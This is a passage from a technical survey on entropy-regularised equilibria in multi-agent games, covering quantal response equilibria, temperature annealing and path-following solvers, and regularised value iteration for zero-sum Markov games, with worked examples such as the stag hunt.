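Lowering τ only from 0.5 to 0.49 moves the new solutions from 0.5 to 0.38 and 0.62. As τ goes to 0, all three branches converge to Nash equilibria, as the theorem requires, but the agents earn 1 at the outer two and only 1/2 at the middle one. When τ is below 1/2, the softmax response has a slope above 1 at the middle solution, so repeated responses magnify any small departure from it.

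Xie and colleagues apply QREs to teams of language models and let the temperature vary by agent and by state. Their condition for a unique equilibrium similarly requires regularisation to outweigh the agents' influence on one another.

Zero-sum games do not need a high temperature. Suppose that π and ρ are two QREs of a one-round, two-player zero-sum game at the same τ. Taking logarithms of the softmax formulas and subtracting gives

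τ (log πᵢ(a) − log ρᵢ(a)) = Qᵢ(a; π₋ᵢ) − Qᵢ(a; ρ₋ᵢ) + cᵢ

where cᵢ does not depend on the action. Multiply by πᵢ(a) − ρᵢ(a) and sum over actions and players. The constants drop out because probabilities sum to one. The left side becomes τ times the sum, over both players, of the KL divergences between πᵢ and ρᵢ in both directions. The right side is a combination of the players' expected payoffs under four pairs of policies. For each pair the two payoffs cancel, so the total is 0. KL divergences are never negative, so they must all be 0, and π and ρ are the same. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* proves this more generally for networks of players whose interactions add up to zero.

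Simultaneous softmax responses can fail to converge to a QRE even when it is unique. In the zero-sum game with payoffs 3 and 1, players who start near the QRE converge to it at τ = 1, with the distance shrinking by about 12% per round. At τ = 0.1 the distance grows by a factor of about 7.5 per round, and the players end up in a cycle much like the one that exact best responses produce.

### Independent learners with a fixed temperature

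Smaller steps are an obvious remedy. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization*, study agents who each use the earlier update that combines the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from the current policy. If c is the weight on the penalty and η = 1/(c+τ) is the step size, the update becomes

new πᵢ(a) ∝ πᵢ(a)^(1−ητ) exp(η Qᵢ(a; π₋ᵢ))

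In the zero-sum game at τ = 0.1, the update converges near the QRE if η is below about 0.35, but the full softmax response corresponds to η = 10.

For one-round games with rewards between 0 and 1 and no restriction on their structure, Sun and colleagues prove linear convergence to the QRE, meaning that the bound on the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor per step. The result requires a temperature of more than twice the total number of actions of all agents, which they acknowledge prevents the QRE from approximating a Nash equilibrium. Their test game, for example, has three agents with 3, 4 and 5 actions, so the theorem requires τ > 24. At such temperatures, an agent's best action is at most exp(1/24) times as likely as its worst, or about 4% more likely.

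Part of this requirement comes from loose estimates in the proof. Suppose we measure the distance between two joint policies by how much their log-probabilities differ, ignoring shifts common to all of an agent's actions. With the bounds from the contraction argument above, a step with η ≤ 1/τ multiplies this distance by at most

1 − η(τ − (n−1)/2)

The update therefore converges linearly whenever τ > (n−1)/2. In the three-agent game this threshold is 1, far below the earlier 24, but at temperatures above it the best action is still at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the worst. For two agents, the matching game shows that no lower threshold works in general, because below τ = 1/2 the QRE that the learners reach can depend on where they start.

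Particular games can need much less regularisation than the worst case. When Sun and colleagues drew the rewards of the three-agent game at random, τ of about 0.1 was enough for linear convergence. With little or no regularisation, the learners failed to converge. Results were similar in a Markov game with three agents, five states and five actions per agent, although the theorem does not cover it.

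They also ran the algorithm on five agents in a ring, where each pair of neighbours played a random zero-sum game with ten actions. At moderate temperatures the learners again converged, to a point where deviating would gain an agent fairly little in the original game. At high temperatures they converged to a worse point, and with too little regularisation they did not converge. The uniqueness result for zero-sum networks implies that the ring has a single QRE at every positive temperature, so this failure came from unstable learning dynamics and not from competing equilibria.

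### Large populations

When there are very many similar agents, we can track the distribution of the population over states instead of each individual. In a mean-field game, a representative agent responds to this distribution, and an equilibrium is a distribution that stays the same when every agent plays the response to it. Akbaş and colleagues study the version with an entropy bonus and long-run average reward. Their iteration computes the softmax policy for the current distribution, moves the population one step under that policy, and repeats.

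They prove that one round of this multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most

1 − ε + K + KC/(2τ)

Here, with probability at least ε, the next state comes from the same distribution regardless of the current state, the action and the population. K bounds how strongly the transition probabilities depend on those three things. C bounds how strongly the agent's Q-values depend on the population, and C itself does not depend on τ. If K < ε and the temperature is high enough, the expression is below 1. The equilibrium distribution is then unique, and the iteration converges to it geometrically.

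Akbaş and colleagues give the example of a communication network in which users choose between a stable, expensive route and a cheap one that gets worse with congestion. The constants are ε = 0.68 and K = 0.20, so the factor is about 0.52 + 0.38/τ, which is below 1 for τ above 0.793. They used τ = 2, where the factor is 0.71, and the iteration took 20 rounds from an even split of good and bad connections. Raising the temperature further cannot bring the factor below 0.52, because that part comes from the population's own movement and its direct effect on the transitions.

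As τ goes to 0, the factor grows without limit and the proof no longer applies. This is consistent with the known fact that mean-field equilibria without regularisation need not be unique, but a second equilibrium does not necessarily appear at 0.793. Akbaş and colleagues also cite Cui and Koeppl's result that, in games with a fixed number of rounds, if the agents choose deterministic exact best responses, the map from one population path to the next is either constant or not Lipschitz continuous.

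## Lowering the temperature: schedules, solution paths and the equilibrium they select

A QRE at a low temperature is close to a Nash equilibrium but much harder to find than one at a high temperature, which is a poor guide to the original game. Annealing therefore starts at a high τ and solves for the QRE, with the uniform policies as the first guess. It then lowers τ a little and solves again from the last answer, repeating until the bound on any agent's gain from deviating, τ log|Aᵢ|/(1−γ), is small enough.

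A stag hunt shows most of what can happen along the way. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare, and catching a stag takes both of them. sGameSolver's *Starting the solver at some equilibrium*, a page from the manual of a program for solving Markov games, uses these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 10 | 1 |
| Hunt hare | 8 | 5 |

If the other hunter picks stag with probability p, stag earns 9p + 1 and hare earns 3p + 5, so stag is better by 6p − 4. The game has three Nash equilibria. Both hunt stag and earn 10 each, both hunt hare and earn 5 each, or both pick stag with probability 2/3 and earn 7 each. Writing λ for 1/τ, the QREs satisfy

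log(p/(1−p)) = λ(6p − 4)

with the same p for both hunters. (As in the matching game, there are no asymmetric solutions.) At λ = 0 the solution is p = 1/2. Against a hunter who flips a coin, stag earns 5.5 and hare earns 6.5, so p falls as soon as λ rises, and the fall makes stag less attractive still:

| τ | Probability of stag | Average reward per hunter |
|---|---|---|
| infinite | 0.5 | 6.00 |
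| 10 | 0.471 | 5.86 |
| 5 | 0.429 | 5.68 |
| 2 | 0.196 | 5.03 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 4.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 5.00 |
| limit | 0 | 5.00 |

The hunters end up with 5 each, less than the 6 they earned by choosing uniformly at random and the 10 that was available.

### Following the path

The QRE conditions are a system of equations in the policies and λ, with one more unknown than equations, so the solutions typically form curves. The curve that starts at λ = 0 is the principal branch, which McKelvey and Palfrey studied in one-round games. *Markov Quantal Response Equilibrium and a Homotopy Method* (Eibelshäuser and Poensgen, 2019) extends the idea to Markov games. It proves that in every finite discounted game a branch connects the unique solution at λ = 0, where all policies are uniform, to a unique limiting Markov perfect equilibrium.

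This makes the branch useful for computation as well as theory. sGameSolver follows it numerically, and its manual includes a run on a random game with 64 states, two players and four actions each. The run took 247 steps and 15 seconds, and stopped at a λ of about 11,500.

Each step has two parts, a prediction and a correction. Bland (2023), in *Computing logit Quantal Response Equilibrium*, sets them out in log-probabilities, which keep every probability positive and make the calculation more stable. For the stag hunt a single unknown is enough, the log-odds of stag, l = log(p/(1−p)). A QRE is a zero of

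H(l, λ) = l − λ(6p − 4)

If λ changes by a small amount Δλ, then H stays at zero, to first order, when l changes by

Δl = (6p − 4) Δλ / (1 − 6λp(1−p))

This is the predictor. For a single step from λ = 0 to λ = 0.5, it gives Δl = −0.5, or p = 0.378. The prediction is poor because the curve bends, and the true solution at λ = 0.5 is p = 0.196. The corrector then holds λ at 0.5 and applies Newton's method, which repeatedly subtracts H/(1 − 6λp(1−p)) from l. Three corrections give p = 0.149, 0.192 and 0.196.

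In larger games the derivatives become matrices, and each player needs an extra equation to make its probabilities sum to one. In Bland's example, a variant of matching pennies, the predictor systematically produces "probabilities" that sum to more than one, and the corrector fixes this. Plain annealing is the same procedure with a cruder predictor, which uses the last solution as its prediction of the next.

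### Where the path turns back

The formula for Δl breaks down where 1 − 6λp(1−p) is zero. This happens at τ ≈ 0.64 and p ≈ 0.88, where two further solutions appear together, but never on the branch that leads to hare. As τ falls from there, one of the new solutions tends to the stag equilibrium and the other to the mixed one. According to sGameSolver's manual, almost all games follow this pattern, with an odd number of equilibria, one connected to the starting point and the others connected to each other in pairs. When the stag solution appears, the hunters on the principal branch are choosing stag about 0.2% of the time, so following that branch cannot lead them to it.

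The principal branch itself can also bend back. Suppose five agents each decide whether to join a project. If all five join, each earns 16. Otherwise those who joined get nothing, and anyone who stays out earns 0.9 whatever happens. When each agent joins with probability p, the QRE condition is

log(p/(1−p)) = (16p⁴ − 0.9)/τ

Solving this for τ gives the temperature at each point of the branch:

| p | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.562 | 0.7 | 0.892 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
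|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ | infinite | 3.37 | 2.79 | 3.47 | 4.37 | 4.12 | 2.79 |

Along the branch, the temperature falls until p = 0.562, rises from 2.79 to 4.37, and then falls to τ = 0, where everyone joins. It rises in the middle stretch because joining becomes attractive very quickly as the others join more often, so at a lower temperature softmax agents would join with probability above p.

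A schedule that only lowers τ cannot follow this branch. At τ = 2.79 it has p near 0.56, but just below that temperature the only QRE is at p ≈ 0.995, so the solver has to jump. The jump is harmless here because that QRE lies on the same branch. In a game with several QREs at that temperature, the one the solver reaches could depend on its step sizes or random seed, and the theorem about a unique limit would no longer apply to the result. Gemp and colleagues cite the economist Theodore Turocy's warning that, even in generic games, the temperature may have to rise for a while to stay on the branch, and his proof that these reversals eventually stop.

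Path-following programs follow the curve around bends by treating λ as another unknown and measuring progress by distance along the curve. Where the curve turns back, λ decreases for a few steps. Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses the method from *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (Turocy, 2005). Gambit's first step has a length of 0.03, and each later step is up to 10% longer or shorter than the one before, depending on how quickly Newton's method converges. Bland's code uses a fixed list of rising λ values for simplicity, so it could not get past a turn.

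### Which equilibrium the path selects

Turocy also proves that in two-player games with two actions each, the principal branch ends at the risk-dominant equilibrium if the responses satisfy a monotonicity property. In a symmetric game like the stag hunt, the risk-dominant action is the better response to an opponent who plays each action with equal probability.

Sometimes this is also the efficient choice. In the earlier game where two agents earn 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right and nothing otherwise, annealing leads to left. Annealing selects an equilibrium reproducibly, but efficiency plays no part in the selection. If a lone stag hunter earned 4 instead of 1, stag would be the better reply to a coin flip and the path would end at stag, even though neither hunter receives that payoff in either pure equilibrium.

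The equilibrium selected also depends on where the path starts, and duplicating an action can shift that starting point. With three identical copies of stag and one of hare, uniform play picks stag with probability 3/4. This is above 2/3, so stag is the better reply from the start and the path ends at stag. With two copies of stag, the path starts at exactly 2/3 and can stay there at every temperature, ending at the mixed equilibrium. A reference policy that picks stag with probability p₀ also moves the start, to p₀, and the path then leads to stag if p₀ is above 2/3 and to hare if it is below.

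The logarithmic tracing procedure, which Eibelshäuser, Klockmann and colleagues (2023) introduced in *The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure*, has the user choose the starting point explicitly by supplying a prior, a guess at how everyone will play. At first each agent responds to the prior alone. The weight then shifts gradually from the prior to the agents' actual policies. A logarithmic penalty keeps the policies away from the boundary, and Eibelshäuser and colleagues show that it vanishes at the end of the path. They also guarantee convergence for every finite discounted Markov game, whereas the older linear version had a guarantee only for generic ones.

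In the stag hunt, a prior that both hunt stag leads to stag, and a prior that both hunt hare leads to hare. sGameSolver's manual also shows how to reach the mixed equilibrium. Under the stag prior, a side path connects it to the hare equilibrium, so the solver starts at hare and runs backwards. With the entropy path, the side path connected the mixed equilibrium to stag instead. Because the prior affects which equilibrium the solver reaches, someone looking for other equilibria can try many priors. sGameSolver's developers find the entropy path more robust but recommend tracing for this search.

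*An interior point differentiable path following method to compute stationary equilibria* (2022) also connects an artificial game with a logarithmic barrier to the Markov game of interest. Barriers help avoid numerical underflow at low temperatures. For an action that is worse by 1, softmax at τ = 0.001 gives a probability of exp(−1000), which is too small for 64-bit floating point, while the log-barrier gives about 0.001. Working in log-probabilities also avoids underflow on the entropy path.

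Two recent papers modify the entropy path for games with hidden information, where equilibrium conditions are harder to state. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the limit of ordinary QREs need not be perfect, meaning robust to small mistakes by other players. This happened in the earlier game, where a risky action kept a probability of one half in the limit because the chance that the risk mattered shrank too fast to make a softmax agent avoid the action.

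In their version, each player responds to opponents who make deliberate mistakes with a probability proportional to a path parameter t, which runs from 1 down to 0. The temperature falls much faster, roughly like exp(1 − 1/t). If an opponent's mistake has probability 0.01t and lowers the payoff of a risky action by 1, the expected loss divided by the temperature is about 8 at t = 0.1 and about 90,000 at t = 0.05. The probability of choosing the risky action therefore goes to zero. They prove that every limit is a perfect equilibrium, and they avoid listing complete plans of play, whose number can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

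Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, seek sequential equilibria, which also require consistent beliefs about hidden information. They remark that Turocy's method may have trouble reaching such an equilibrium with the desired accuracy. In their own method, each player solves a strictly convex problem with an entropy barrier at every point where it must act.

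### Annealing by gradient descent

All these methods need the payoffs in full. A game with 7 players and 21 actions each has 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, joint actions, which is too many to work through at every step. The sample-based method of Gemp and colleagues tries to stay near the principal branch using only sampled play. Its loss adds up what each player could gain, in the regularised game, by switching to its softmax best response:

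L(π) = Σᵢ [ regularised value of i's best response − regularised value of πᵢ ]

The loss is zero exactly at a QRE. The algorithm starts from uniform play at τ = 100, descends the estimated gradient of the loss, and halves τ whenever the estimated loss drops below a threshold.

Gemp and colleagues prove convergence to the end of the principal branch when gradients are exact and λ increases in small enough steps. They assume that the branch neither splits nor turns back, that the QRE moves at a bounded rate as λ rises, and that descent succeeds from anywhere within some fixed distance of each QRE. Each solution is then close enough to the next QRE for descent to reach it. The first two assumptions rule out the five-agent project above. For sampled gradients, which are biased, they only sketch an argument.

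The experiments are more encouraging than the theory. In a four-player version of Colonel Blotto, each player has 66 ways to divide 10 coins among three battlefields. Gambit's path follower took 101 minutes to reach λ = 1 with a loss of 0.066, while the sampling method reached a lower loss in about three minutes. The largest test was a seven-player game in which each player picks one of 21 trained bots to play Diplomacy for it. The estimated loss fell below 0.03 in fewer than 100 iterations, which used less than 2.5% of the simulated matches needed to estimate every payoff.

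In a smaller Diplomacy game with five bots, a version without an entropy bonus got stuck at a point that was not an equilibrium. The researchers wanted a single equilibrium to rank the bots, and a reproducible way to select one is useful for that even if the equilibrium has no other merit.

Convex Markov games, with their more general utilities, need a different loss. Gemp and colleagues add τ times the entropy of the occupancy measure to each agent's utility. They then take the gradient with respect to that measure and project it onto the directions that the flow equations permit. The loss Lτ is the sum over agents of the squared lengths of these projected gradients, and it bounds the exploitability in the original game:

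exploitability ≤ τ log(|S| max|Aᵢ|) + √(2n Lτ)

Here |S| is the number of states and n is the number of agents. For two agents with four states and two actions each, the first term is 0.021 at τ = 0.01, and the second is equally small if √Lτ is about 0.01. Without the bonus, the loss would have the same flaw at deterministic equilibria as the projected gradient of a linear objective.

Gemp and colleagues state that their algorithm has no convergence guarantee. The loss is not convex, so descent can stop at a poor point. The start of the path is also hard to find, because it requires maximising the entropy of all the occupancy measures at once, which is a non-convex problem. In the earlier settings, the path simply started at uniform play. The bound partly makes up for these difficulties, since it holds for any policies and can be evaluated wherever the descent stops.

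In one experiment, agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and remembered the last round. Descent with annealing found an approximate equilibrium in which an agent cooperates 73% of the time after mutual cooperation and defects 81% of the time after mutual defection. Each agent earned 0.47 per round. sGameSolver's path ended at constant defection, which earns 0.33. Gemp and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of entropy. They argue that a bonus for visiting all states evenly makes the agents spend time in mutual cooperation early on, and that some of this cooperation remains when the bonus fades. This is plausible, but the two methods differ in their solver as well as their bonus.

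They also replaced the bonus with a fading penalty for departing from the occupancy measure of human players. The resulting policies earned 0.48, slightly above the human 0.46. No agent could gain more than 0.00014 by deviating from any state, compared with up to 0.47 under the human policies. In a harder problem, where two agents had to pass through a doorway and reach their goals together, the final exploitability was about 7% of each agent's utility.

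### What low temperatures cost

Near a mixed equilibrium, lowering τ slows the solver down. Take the earlier zero-sum game with payoffs 3 and 1, and the update of Sun and colleagues with step size η. The players spiral around the QRE, and close to it each step multiplies their distance by

√((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²)

where ω is about 0.75 at low temperatures. The first term pulls the players in and the second pushes them outwards, so the step has to be small, with the best η close to τ/ω². Even then the distance shrinks only by a fraction of about τ²/(2ω²) per step. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 260 steps at τ = 0.1 and about 26,000 at τ = 0.01.

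Sampling makes this worse. The sample-based gradient contains the derivative of the softmax responses, so errors in the estimated payoffs matter more as τ falls. Gemp and colleagues found that moderate temperatures worked best in Blotto, because the sampled gradients pointed in the wrong direction when entropy was too low, while too much entropy changed the game the players were solving.

The solver converges more easily near a pure equilibrium. At τ = 0.5 each hunter's response barely depends on the other's, and repeated softmax responses settle on hare almost at once. Exploration is the problem there, because an agent that learns from experience tries an action with gap g about exp(−g/τ) times as often as its best one. For g = 1, it goes around 22,000 rounds between tries at τ = 0.1 and nearly 500 million at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.5 the two hunters choose stag in the same round about once in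 nine million rounds. If the payoffs changed, or if the agents had underestimated an action early on, they would take a very long time to notice.

### Choosing a schedule

How fast should τ fall, then? Suppose an agent learns from its own play and has two actions, one worse than the other by 1. The table compares three schedules, where t is the round and the logarithmic schedule starts at t = 2:

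| Schedule | τ at round 10,000 | Expected tries of the worse action by then | Expected tries over all time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, 10^(−t/5000) | 0.01 | 392 | 392 |
| Polynomial, 1/√t | 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Logarithmic, 1/log t | 0.109 | 8.3 | unlimited |

With τ = c/log t, the factor exp(−g/τ) becomes t^(−g/c). Its sum over all rounds is infinite when c is at least g, so the agent never stops trying the action. Under the other two schedules the sum is finite, and the agent eventually stops trying the action for good. However, the logarithmic schedule would reach τ = 0.01 only after about 10⁴³ rounds. A c small enough to reach that temperature by round 10,000 would reduce the expected number of tries to about 0.0005.

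The polynomial schedule does badly here because it cools quickly at the start, reaching τ = 0.1 by round 100, when the geometric schedule is still at 0.95. For a fixed number of rounds, the time spent at moderate temperatures can matter more than the schedule's asymptotic behaviour.

A slower schedule does not help with equilibrium selection, however. It follows the principal branch more closely, and in the stag hunt that branch ends at the equilibrium where both players hunt hare.

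A program that is given the payoffs does not need to explore, so a geometric schedule is the natural choice. Halving takes τ from 100 to below 0.01 in 14 stages. If the work per stage grows like 1/τ², as in the zero-sum example, each stage takes four times as much work as the one before, and all the earlier stages together add at most a third to the work of the last. Gambit's step-size rule produces a similar schedule. In the sample run in its manual, λ passes one million and is growing by 10% per step by the end.

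Schedules also differ in whether they lower τ at fixed intervals or wait until the solver's loss is low enough. For the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Gemp and colleagues divided τ by ten every 1,000 iterations, regardless of the loss. In another experiment, with warehouse robots, they multiplied τ by 0.8, but only after at least 50 iterations and once the loss was below 0.1. Waiting is safer where the QRE changes quickly with τ, as it does between τ = 5 and τ = 1 in the stag hunt, although a loss threshold cannot detect that the solver has jumped to another branch. In two-player zero-sum games, where each temperature has only one QRE, some adaptive schedules have proven convergence rates.

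The evidence that annealing beats a well-chosen fixed temperature is mixed. In the Diplomacy game with 21 bots, the annealed version of the sample-based method reached a lower loss than the fixed temperatures that Gemp and colleagues tried. In Blotto it only matched them, but it did not require finding the right temperature first.

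## Value iteration in two-player zero-sum games

The methods for following a solution path work on every agent's policy in every state at once. When two agents have exactly opposed rewards, a simpler method can track just one number per state. If the row player plays a and the column player plays b in state s, the row player receives r(s, a, b) and the column player receives −r(s, a, b). Their policies in a state are μ and ν, respectively.

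With a single round, the game is just a matrix M of payoffs to the row player. Its value is

val(M) = max over μ of min over ν of Σ μ(a) M(a, b) ν(b)

By von Neumann's minimax theorem, swapping the maximum and the minimum gives the same number. A matrix game can have many equilibria, but the row player earns val(M) in all of them. The players can therefore assign a value to a state without first choosing which equilibrium to play there.

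### Shapley's operator

Given a guess V for the values, Shapley's method builds a matrix at each state from the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state:

M(a, b) = r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

It then replaces V(s) with val(M) and repeats. The only change from ordinary value iteration is that val takes the place of the maximum.

The method converges for much the same reason. If no entry of a matrix changes by more than d, either player can keep its old optimal policy and be at most d worse off, so the value changes by at most d. Two guesses that differ by at most d in every state produce matrices whose entries differ by at most γd, so the operator is a contraction with factor γ. Its only fixed point is V⋆, and optimal policies for the matrices built from V⋆ form a Markov perfect equilibrium.

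Computing val(M) means solving a linear programme to find the largest v such that some μ earns at least v against every column. In *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020) point out that minimax-Q, Littman's learning version of the method, has to solve a linear programme at every update, which makes it infeasible for large games.

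For example, suppose the earlier zero-sum game with payoffs 3 and 1 repeats until both players choose their first action in the same round, with γ = 0.9. If the game is worth v at the start of a round, the matrix has rows (3, 0.9v) and (0.9v, 1 + 0.9v). Starting from 0, Shapley's method gives 0.75, 1.37, 1.87 and converges to 2.883. Each player then chooses its first action with probability 0.712, compared with 0.25 in the one-round game. The column player loses 3 when the game ends, which is only slightly worse than continuing and losing about 2.6 on average in later rounds.

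### Adding entropy for both players

Now pay each player τ times the entropy of its policy, and charge its opponent for it so that the game stays zero-sum. The value of a matrix becomes

val_τ(M) = max over μ of min over ν of [ Σ μ(a) M(a, b) ν(b) + τH(μ) − τH(ν) ]

A player cannot affect the opponent's entropy within the round, so its best response is the usual softmax. The saddle points of the bracketed expression are therefore exactly the QREs of the matrix game, and the QRE is unique by the earlier KL-divergence argument.

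Over several rounds, this game differs slightly from the one in the earlier sections, where each agent collected only its own entropy bonus. Here a player's return also falls by the amount of its opponent's bonus, so the player has some reason to avoid states in which the opponent will randomise a lot. The difference disappears in the zero-temperature limit because all the bonuses go to zero.

Putting val_τ in place of val gives the regularised Shapley operator. If no entry of M changes by more than d, the bracket changes by at most d for every pair of policies, and so does its max–min. The operator is therefore still a contraction with factor γ, whatever the temperature, as Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, also state. Call its fixed point V_τ. The entropy terms raise the bracket by at most τ log|A| and lower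 it by at most τ log|B|, where |A| and |B| are the numbers of actions of the row and column players. The same steps as for a single agent then give

−τ log|B|/(1−γ) ≤ V_τ(s) − V⋆(s) ≤ τ log|A|/(1−γ)

so V_τ tends to V⋆ in every state as τ goes to 0. The upper limit is exact if all rewards are zero and the column player has only one action.

In the example, solving for the fixed point numerically gives:

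| τ | V_τ − V⋆ | First action, row | First action, column | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.164 | 0.442 | 0.609 | 1.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.635 | 0.756 | 0.069 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.007 |
| limit | 0 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0 |

The duality gap is the sum of what each player could gain in the original game by deviating alone. It shrinks in proportion to τ, like the bias in the policies. The error in the value shrinks like τ² here, because the two players have the same entropy at the Nash equilibrium and their entropy bonuses cancel to first order. When the entropies differ, the bonuses don't cancel and the error is proportional to τ.

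One can also lower the temperature during the iteration. A step at temperature τₜ differs from Shapley's step by at most τₜ times the logarithm of the larger of the two players' action counts, so the values converge to V⋆ whenever τₜ goes to 0, as in the single-agent result of Pan and colleagues.

In a matrix game with several equilibria, the QREs still have a limit. Let (μ_τ, ν_τ) be the QRE and (μ⋆, ν⋆) any Nash equilibrium. In the regularised game, neither player can gain by switching from its QRE policy to its Nash policy. In the original game, μ⋆ earns at least val(M) against ν_τ, and μ_τ earns at most val(M) against ν⋆. Combining these inequalities leaves

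H(μ⋆) + H(ν⋆) ≤ H(μ_τ) + H(ν_τ)

so any limit is a Nash equilibrium with the highest possible total entropy. There is just one, because the equilibria of a zero-sum matrix game form a convex set and entropy is strictly concave. This need not carry over to Markov games, where the matrices themselves change with τ. The earlier left-or-right problem is a zero-sum game against an opponent with a single action, and its limit was 0.651 instead of one half.

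### Turns and simultaneous moves

In games like chess, only one player acts in each state, and val_τ has a closed form. It is the soft value in states where the row player moves, and the soft minimum −τ log Σ exp(−Q(b)/τ) in states where the column player moves. Regularised value iteration is then no harder than for a single agent. If both players move at once, each player's softmax policy depends on the other's, and the algorithm has to solve for the QRE numerically in every state at every iteration.

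Guan and colleagues use the closed forms anyway. For each action of the row player, their update takes a soft minimum over the column player's actions, and then it takes a soft maximum over the results. This formula is correct if the column player sees the row player's action before replying. In matching pennies, it gives a value close to −1 at low temperatures, although the game's value is 0.

Guan and colleagues avoid this problem by raising the temperature instead of lowering it. They penalise departures from reference policies, which they periodically recompute as Nash policies using linear programmes. As the temperature rises, the penalty keeps the players closer to these references. The algorithm converges to a Nash equilibrium under some regularity assumptions, and it was much faster than existing methods in their tests. But it relies on an exact solver for the equilibrium, and they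 do not analyse the limit as τ goes to 0.

### Solving each state by prediction

Cen, Wei and Chi do solve for the QRE, using only multiplications and exponentials. Their starting point is the update of Sun and colleagues, which for the row player is

new μ(a) ∝ μ(a)^(1−ητ) exp(η Σ M(a, b) ν(b))

The column player's update is the same, with its own payoffs −M(a, b).

The players spiral around the QRE because each responds to a policy the other is about to replace. If each could respond to the opponent's next policy, the KL divergence between the QRE and the current policies would shrink by a factor of 1 − ητ per step, for any step size η up to 1/τ. The players cannot compute this update because each new policy depends on the other. At η = 1/τ, the update equations are the same as the QRE conditions.

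A good guess at the next policy turns out to be enough. Each step of the algorithm has two parts:

1. Both players apply the update above to (μ, ν), which gives a prediction (μ̄, ν̄).
2. They go back to (μ, ν) and apply the update again, but with ν̄ in place of ν and μ̄ in place of μ inside the exponentials.

A variant, the optimistic multiplicative weights update, reuses the payoffs from the previous prediction in the first part of each step. This halves the number of payoff evaluations per step, but the steps must be about half as long.

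Cen, Wei and Chi prove that the prediction preserves the factor of 1 − ητ if η is at most 1/(τ + 2m), where m is the largest absolute entry of M. From a uniform start, the initial KL divergence is at most log|A| + log|B|, so the number of actions hardly affects the running time. Unlike earlier results for the optimistic update without entropy, their proof doesn't assume that the original game has a unique equilibrium.

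In the one-round game with payoffs 3 and 1, the simultaneous update needed about 26,000 steps at τ = 0.01 to cut the players' distance to the QRE by a factor of ten, even with the best step size. Linearising the two-part update near the QRE gives about 245 steps for the same reduction. The theorem guarantees it within about 2,800 steps, so its bound is rather loose here.

### The outer loop and the choice of temperature

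For a Markov game, the algorithm uses this solver within value iteration. In each round, it builds the matrix M for every state from the current values, runs the solver from uniform policies for a fixed number of steps, and takes the regularised payoff of the resulting policies as the state's new value. The solver is approximate, but if each round introduces an error of at most e, the accumulated error is at most e/(1−γ).

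To see how long this takes, note that the outer loop needs about 1/(1−γ) updates to reduce the error by a factor of e ≈ 2.7. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the entries of M can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so the step size has to be proportional to 1−γ. Each factor of 2.7 in the inner loop then takes a number of steps proportional to 1/((1−γ)τ). Up to logarithmic factors, the total is

1/((1−γ)² τ)

The number of states enters only through logarithms, although every step does involve an update in every state.

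This is the cost of finding the QRE at a fixed temperature. For the original game, the duality gap is at most the gap in the regularised game plus τ(log|A| + log|B|)/(1−γ). To guarantee a gap of at most ε, one can therefore set

τ = (1−γ) ε / (2(log|A| + log|B|))

and run the algorithm until the regularised gap is at most ε/2. The total becomes 1/((1−γ)³ε), again up to logarithms. With γ = 0.9, five actions per player and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the range of possible values, τ is about 0.0016. Each factor of 2.7 then takes around 13,000 inner steps.

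### One loop instead of two

The nested version makes the players finish solving one set of matrices before they move on to the next. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, drop the inner loop. After every single policy step, they also move the values a little:

new V(s) = (1 − ητ) V(s) + ητ × (regularised payoff of the predicted policies in state s)

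Since ητ is small, the matrices change slowly and the policies can keep up with them.

With |S| states, the error bound is multiplied by 1 − (1−γ)ητ/4 at each step, provided that η is at most (1−γ)³/(32,000|S|). Convergence to the QRE at a fixed temperature is again linear, and reaching a Nash gap of ε takes on the order of |S|/((1−γ)⁵ε) steps, ignoring logarithms. The bound is worse than for the nested version, and the constants are much worse. With ten states and the numbers from the previous example, the largest permitted step size is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, and reducing the error bound by a factor of 2.7 would take around eight trillion steps. Such a small step size is impractical, and Cen and colleagues describe the dependence on the number of states as a worst case. For games with a fixed number of rounds H, they can allow step sizes up to 1/(8H), and the number of steps is of order H³/ε.

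*Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) lowers the temperature τ during the run. The players take turns making ordinary gradient steps on the parameters of a softmax policy. If τ is held constant in stages and drops by a fixed factor between them, reaching error ε takes on the order of ε⁻³ gradient steps. If τ instead falls slightly at every step k, the error shrinks like k^(−1/3), which is the same rate. In their comparison of methods, Cen and colleagues list this guarantee as covering only one of the two players.

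All of these algorithms assume that each player knows exactly what each of its actions would earn against the opponent's current policy. In the single-loop version, the players must also tell each other the entropy of their policies, because the value update depends on both entropies.

### Agents that see only their own rewards

A learning agent usually knows much less. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel, Menard and colleagues, 2025) proves that when each player sees the state, its own action and its own reward, but never the opponent's action, the gap of the policies actually played cannot, in general, shrink faster than t^(−1/4), even in a matrix game, where t is the number of rounds.

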